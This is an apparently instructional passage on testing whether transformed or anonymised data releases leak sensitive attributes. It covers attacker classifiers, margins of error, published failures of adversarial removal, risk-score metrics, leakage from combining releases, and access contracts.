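Different classifiers can detect an attribute from different patterns in the data. Logistic regression mainly detects shifted averages. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel or a random forest can also detect differences in spread, and a neural network can combine many weak signals. It makes sense to try all four and to tune them as carefully as the task model. Chen and colleagues trained their attackers for 200 passes through the motion data, as many as they used for their filter.

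Running the same attackers on the original records shows whether they are any good. If they cannot predict s there, their failure on the release means little. The comparison also provides a scale, which Chen and colleagues call the normalised accuracy gain:

(accuracy on the release − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy on the originals − accuracy of guessing).

With the MaSS filter, the new attacker recognised gender in 83.7% of cases, compared with 98.0% on the original data and 57.0% by guessing. The attacker therefore kept 26.7 of its 41.0 percentage points of advantage over guessing, or 65%.

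If the attacker is more accurate when trained on all of its data than on half, a real attacker with more data will probably do better than the one in the test. In the experiment by Jayaraman and Evans, imputation was far more precise with 5,000 known records than with 500, so a test that stopped at 500 would have badly underestimated the attack's precision. The attackers in the X-ray study trained on only about 2,800 images, and a large hospital could have many more.

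The results should appear separately for each task label, next to the chance level and the score achievable from y alone. In the X-ray study, the LEACE release passed two standard checks that lacked this breakdown, despite its conditional leakage.

### How many test records

If an attacker's true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on n independent test records has a 95% margin of error of about

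1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5/√n. A margin of 2 points therefore requires n = (1.96 · 0.5/0.02)² = 2,401 records. A margin of 5 points requires about 384, and a margin of 1 point about 9,600. An attacker who scores 51% on 2,401 records could have a true accuracy between 49% and 53%, so a small leak cannot be distinguished from none.

When chance is far from 50%, fewer records give the same margin. If the task is to identify one of 20 people, chance is 5%, and at that accuracy 456 records are enough for a margin of 2 points. That is large relative to 5%, though, and a margin of 1 point takes about 1,825 records.

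The formula assumes that the records are independent, but records from the same person are not. Suppose that 24 people contribute 100 records each, and that the attacker gets either all of a person's records right or all of them wrong. The 2,400 records then provide only as much information as 24 independent ones, and the margin is 20 points. To allow for this, He and colleagues draw 1,000 random samples of patients with replacement, keeping each patient's records together, and recalculate the result for each sample.

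The requirement also applies to each task label separately. Each test group in the X-ray study had 3,848 images, but only 34 showed a tube without a collapsed lung. If an attacker detects about half of these tubes, the margin of error on that detection rate is 17 percentage points.

Testing an attacker who guesses only when confident takes even more records. If the attacker is confident about 1% of people, 2,401 records yield only 24 guesses. Even if all 24 are right, the true precision could be as low as 86%, according to the Wilson interval, a standard formula that also works for percentages near 0 or 100. By default, Francis continues the test at least until the Wilson interval for precision is no more than 10 percentage points wide.

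### Tests that gave false comfort

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) is the best-known warning about weak tests. Elazar and Goldberg trained neural networks to turn tweets into vectors for predicting either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They used gradient reversal to train each network to also defeat a simulated attacker that tried to predict the tweet author's race (inferred mainly from dialect), gender or age. By the end of training, the simulated attacker's accuracy was about 50%, the chance level.

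Elazar and Goldberg then froze the networks and trained new attackers on the vectors. The new attackers had the same architecture as the simulated ones and used the same tweets.

| Task | Hidden attribute | New attacker, no protection | New attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
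| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender and age, the training had removed only about a fifth of the attacker's small advantage over guessing. For race in the sentiment task, the attacker's accuracy rose to 59.7% on tweets not used in the training, so even the new attackers' results in the table may be too low.

Training against five simulated attackers at once lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the simulated attacker's score "cannot be trusted" and that owners must check it with a separately trained attacker. In 2025, tests by Chen and colleagues showed that many later filters still had the same weakness.

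A new attacker can also be too weak. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) tested adversarial training on health records, where the task was to estimate the risk of death and the hidden attribute was age. It found much more leakage than Xie and colleagues had reported in 2017. The 2017 test used logistic regression, which is weaker than the simulated attacker that the filter was trained to defeat.

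Song and Shmatikov then developed a stronger attack. The attacker first trains an unprotected network to predict s from original records. Next, the attacker trains a second network to convert each protected vector into the vector the unprotected network produces for the same record. Finally, the attacker trains a classifier for s on the converted vectors.

| Hidden attribute | Guessing | No protection | Protected, ordinary attack | Protected, conversion attack |
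|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group of a patient | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| Race in a face image | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Type of scene in a photo | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Author of a tweet | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |

The conversion puts the information in the protected vector into a form that the classifier can use more easily, without adding any information about the record. On the face images, the filter appeared to remove almost half of the attacker's advantage under the ordinary attack, but the conversion attack showed that most of that advantage remained.

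A successful attack proves that a release leaks the sensitive attribute. If an attack fails, the release may still leak, because a different classifier, or the same one with other training data or settings, might succeed. It is reasonable to become more confident in a release as more and stronger attacks fail, but no number of failed attacks guarantees that it doesn't leak.

Song and Shmatikov suspected that some tasks cannot be learned without also learning sensitive attributes. Later results are more encouraging for attributes the owner can name. Chen and colleagues used their substitution method, PASS, to hide gender, accent, age and identity together in voice recordings. New attackers did no better than guessing on any of the four, and a classifier still recognised the spoken digit with 99.4% accuracy.

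### Risk scores for released tables

Researchers who study synthetic and anonymised tables have tried to condense such tests into a score that an owner can compare with a limit. Francis combines precision P and recall R into

score = P · (1 − (log R / log R_min)³),

where R_min is the recall below which precision no longer counts, by default 1 in 10,000. Suppose that guessing is right for 50% of people. An attack identifies 1% of people about whom it is right 90% of the time, and guesses for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is only 50.4%, which looks harmless. But for the confident guesses, the score is 0.9 · (1 − 0.5³) = 0.79.

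Francis then subtracts the score of the best prediction possible without the person's own record, and divides by the largest possible improvement over this baseline. If the baseline score is 0.5, the result is (0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.58. Francis considers results below 0.5 safe and results above 0.75 serious. Since 0.58 falls between the two, an owner should look more closely at this attack. The cut-offs and the weight given to recall are judgements, and owners can change them.

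*RAPID* (Templo, Thees and Müller, 2026) proposes a measure that is easier to explain. The attacker trains a model on the released table and applies it to real people whose other attributes are known. The measure is the share of people for whom the model's confidence in the true value exceeds what the value's frequency alone would justify, by a margin the owner sets. For a numeric attribute such as income, it is the share of predictions close enough to the true value. The method gives a result for each person, so the owner can see which groups are most exposed.

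RAPID is an "upper bound" on risk, as its abstract calls it, only in a limited sense. The test makes the pessimistic assumption that the attacker knows the other attributes of everyone in the original data. But it uses a particular predictive model, and an attacker with a better model could infer more, so RAPID is not a worst-case bound, as the paper itself states. Its baseline is also weaker than Francis's, so it counts as risk much of what imputation could achieve.

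Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked 13 privacy experts, including Francis, to rate 11 statements over three rounds. The experts agreed on ten. Three of these are also useful for testing transformed records:

- An owner should treat an attribute risk as too high only if it exceeds both a relative and an absolute limit. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold, but the attacker is still almost always wrong.
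- If the method is random, the owner should test several outputs and report how much they vary. PASS and added noise are random in this sense.
- Differential privacy does not replace the test unless ε is close to 0.

All three papers focus on tables. For transformed records, a score calculated only from the target's other known attributes would not account for what the target's own transformed record reveals.

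### What can go wrong after release

*An attribute that nobody listed becomes sensitive.* The owner of walking data may hide each person's sex and later find that the releases also show who smokes. Vectors can reveal an attribute even if it never varied in the training data. Song and Shmatikov trained classifiers to recognise gender from faces of a single race, then used the classifiers' internal vectors to predict race for faces of four races. The predictions were 61% to 62% accurate, about the same as when the training data included all four races, and well above the 42.5% for guessing. An owner could not have fitted an eraser for race to the single-race data, because it had no examples of other races to compare.

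*The population changes.* In the phone example, the weights (2, −1) hid body weight because a heavy wearer added (2, 4) to the record. If people start carrying their phones in a different pocket, a heavy wearer might add (3, 4) instead, which raises the release by 2 · 3 − 4 = 2. The release is then 1 for light walkers, 3 for heavy walkers, 7 for light joggers and 9 for heavy joggers, so anyone can work out both labels from it.

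An eraser is slightly inaccurate for new people even without such a change. He and colleagues show that when the attribute is easy to detect, the squared difference in averages that remains after erasure is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting records, so doubling the records halves it.

*Someone combines two releases of the same records.* For example, a record with M = 4 features, x = (3, 1, 2, 5), might be released through two projections with two columns each.

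| Release | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| First projection | x₁ + x₂ = 4 | x₃ + x₄ = 7 |
| Second projection | x₁ − x₂ = 2 | x₃ − x₄ = −3 |

Neither release determines any of the features, but together they determine all four:

x₁ = (4 + 2)/2 = 3, x₂ = (4 − 2)/2 = 1, x₃ = (7 − 3)/2 = 2, x₄ = (7 + 3)/2 = 5.

The columns of the two projections, placed side by side, form a 4 × 4 matrix A = [W₁ W₂], and the combined release is Aᵀx. If the four columns are linearly independent, Aᵀ has an inverse, and multiplying the release by it recovers x exactly. Two independent random projections with continuous entries meet this condition with probability 1. For the HAR motion data, 29 random projections with 20 columns each would be enough to recover all 561 features.

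Combining releases is much riskier with erasers because each release keeps nearly the whole record. For a binary attribute, LEACE removes one dimension of a 768-dimensional embedding. If an owner sends one hospital embeddings with sex erased and another hospital the same embeddings with smoking erased, the hospitals can together reconstruct the original embeddings, including both attributes, as long as the two removed directions differ. Refitting an eraser after a population change creates the same problem if the owner releases the old records again.

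The attacker doesn't need to know the transforms. If the records can be matched, for example because they are in the same order, the attacker can train a classifier on both releases side by side. The owner should run this test before every further release. Francis's software supports it for tables, since it accepts several released tables at once and its attack searches all of them for the best match.

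| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted attribute becomes sensitive | A new attacker trained on stored releases predicts it better than guessing | Refit the transform for future releases; have recipients delete old copies |
| The population changes | In a new labelled sample, the averages for s = 0 and s = 1 move apart, or attackers do better than before | Pause releases, refit on recent data and repeat the whole test |
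| Someone combines releases | An attacker does better with both releases than with either one | Use one transform that hides all listed attributes, keep a log of releases, and forbid recipients to link them |
| A stronger attacker appears | Accuracy rises with more data or a new type of classifier | Use a nonlinear eraser, or stop giving out records |

The owner can detect the first two failures only by continuing to collect labels for some people after the release. Refitting also does not change the copies recipients already have.

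### Access limits and contracts

To limit who gets a release and what recipients may do with it, He and colleagues suggest access restrictions and data use agreements. Their own X-rays come from a controlled-access collection. A contract could forbid recipients to predict anything except y, to link releases or to pass them on, and could require them to delete old copies on request. Song and Shmatikov similarly argue that regulators should focus on how people use a model, because nobody can list everything it has learned.

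A contract does not reduce what a release reveals, and violations may be hard to detect because a recipient can train an attacker in private. Contracts work best with a few known recipients who would suffer if caught breaking them, and offer little protection for a public download. If a recipient needs only predictions of y, the owner can keep the records, run the recipient's model on them and send back the predicted labels.
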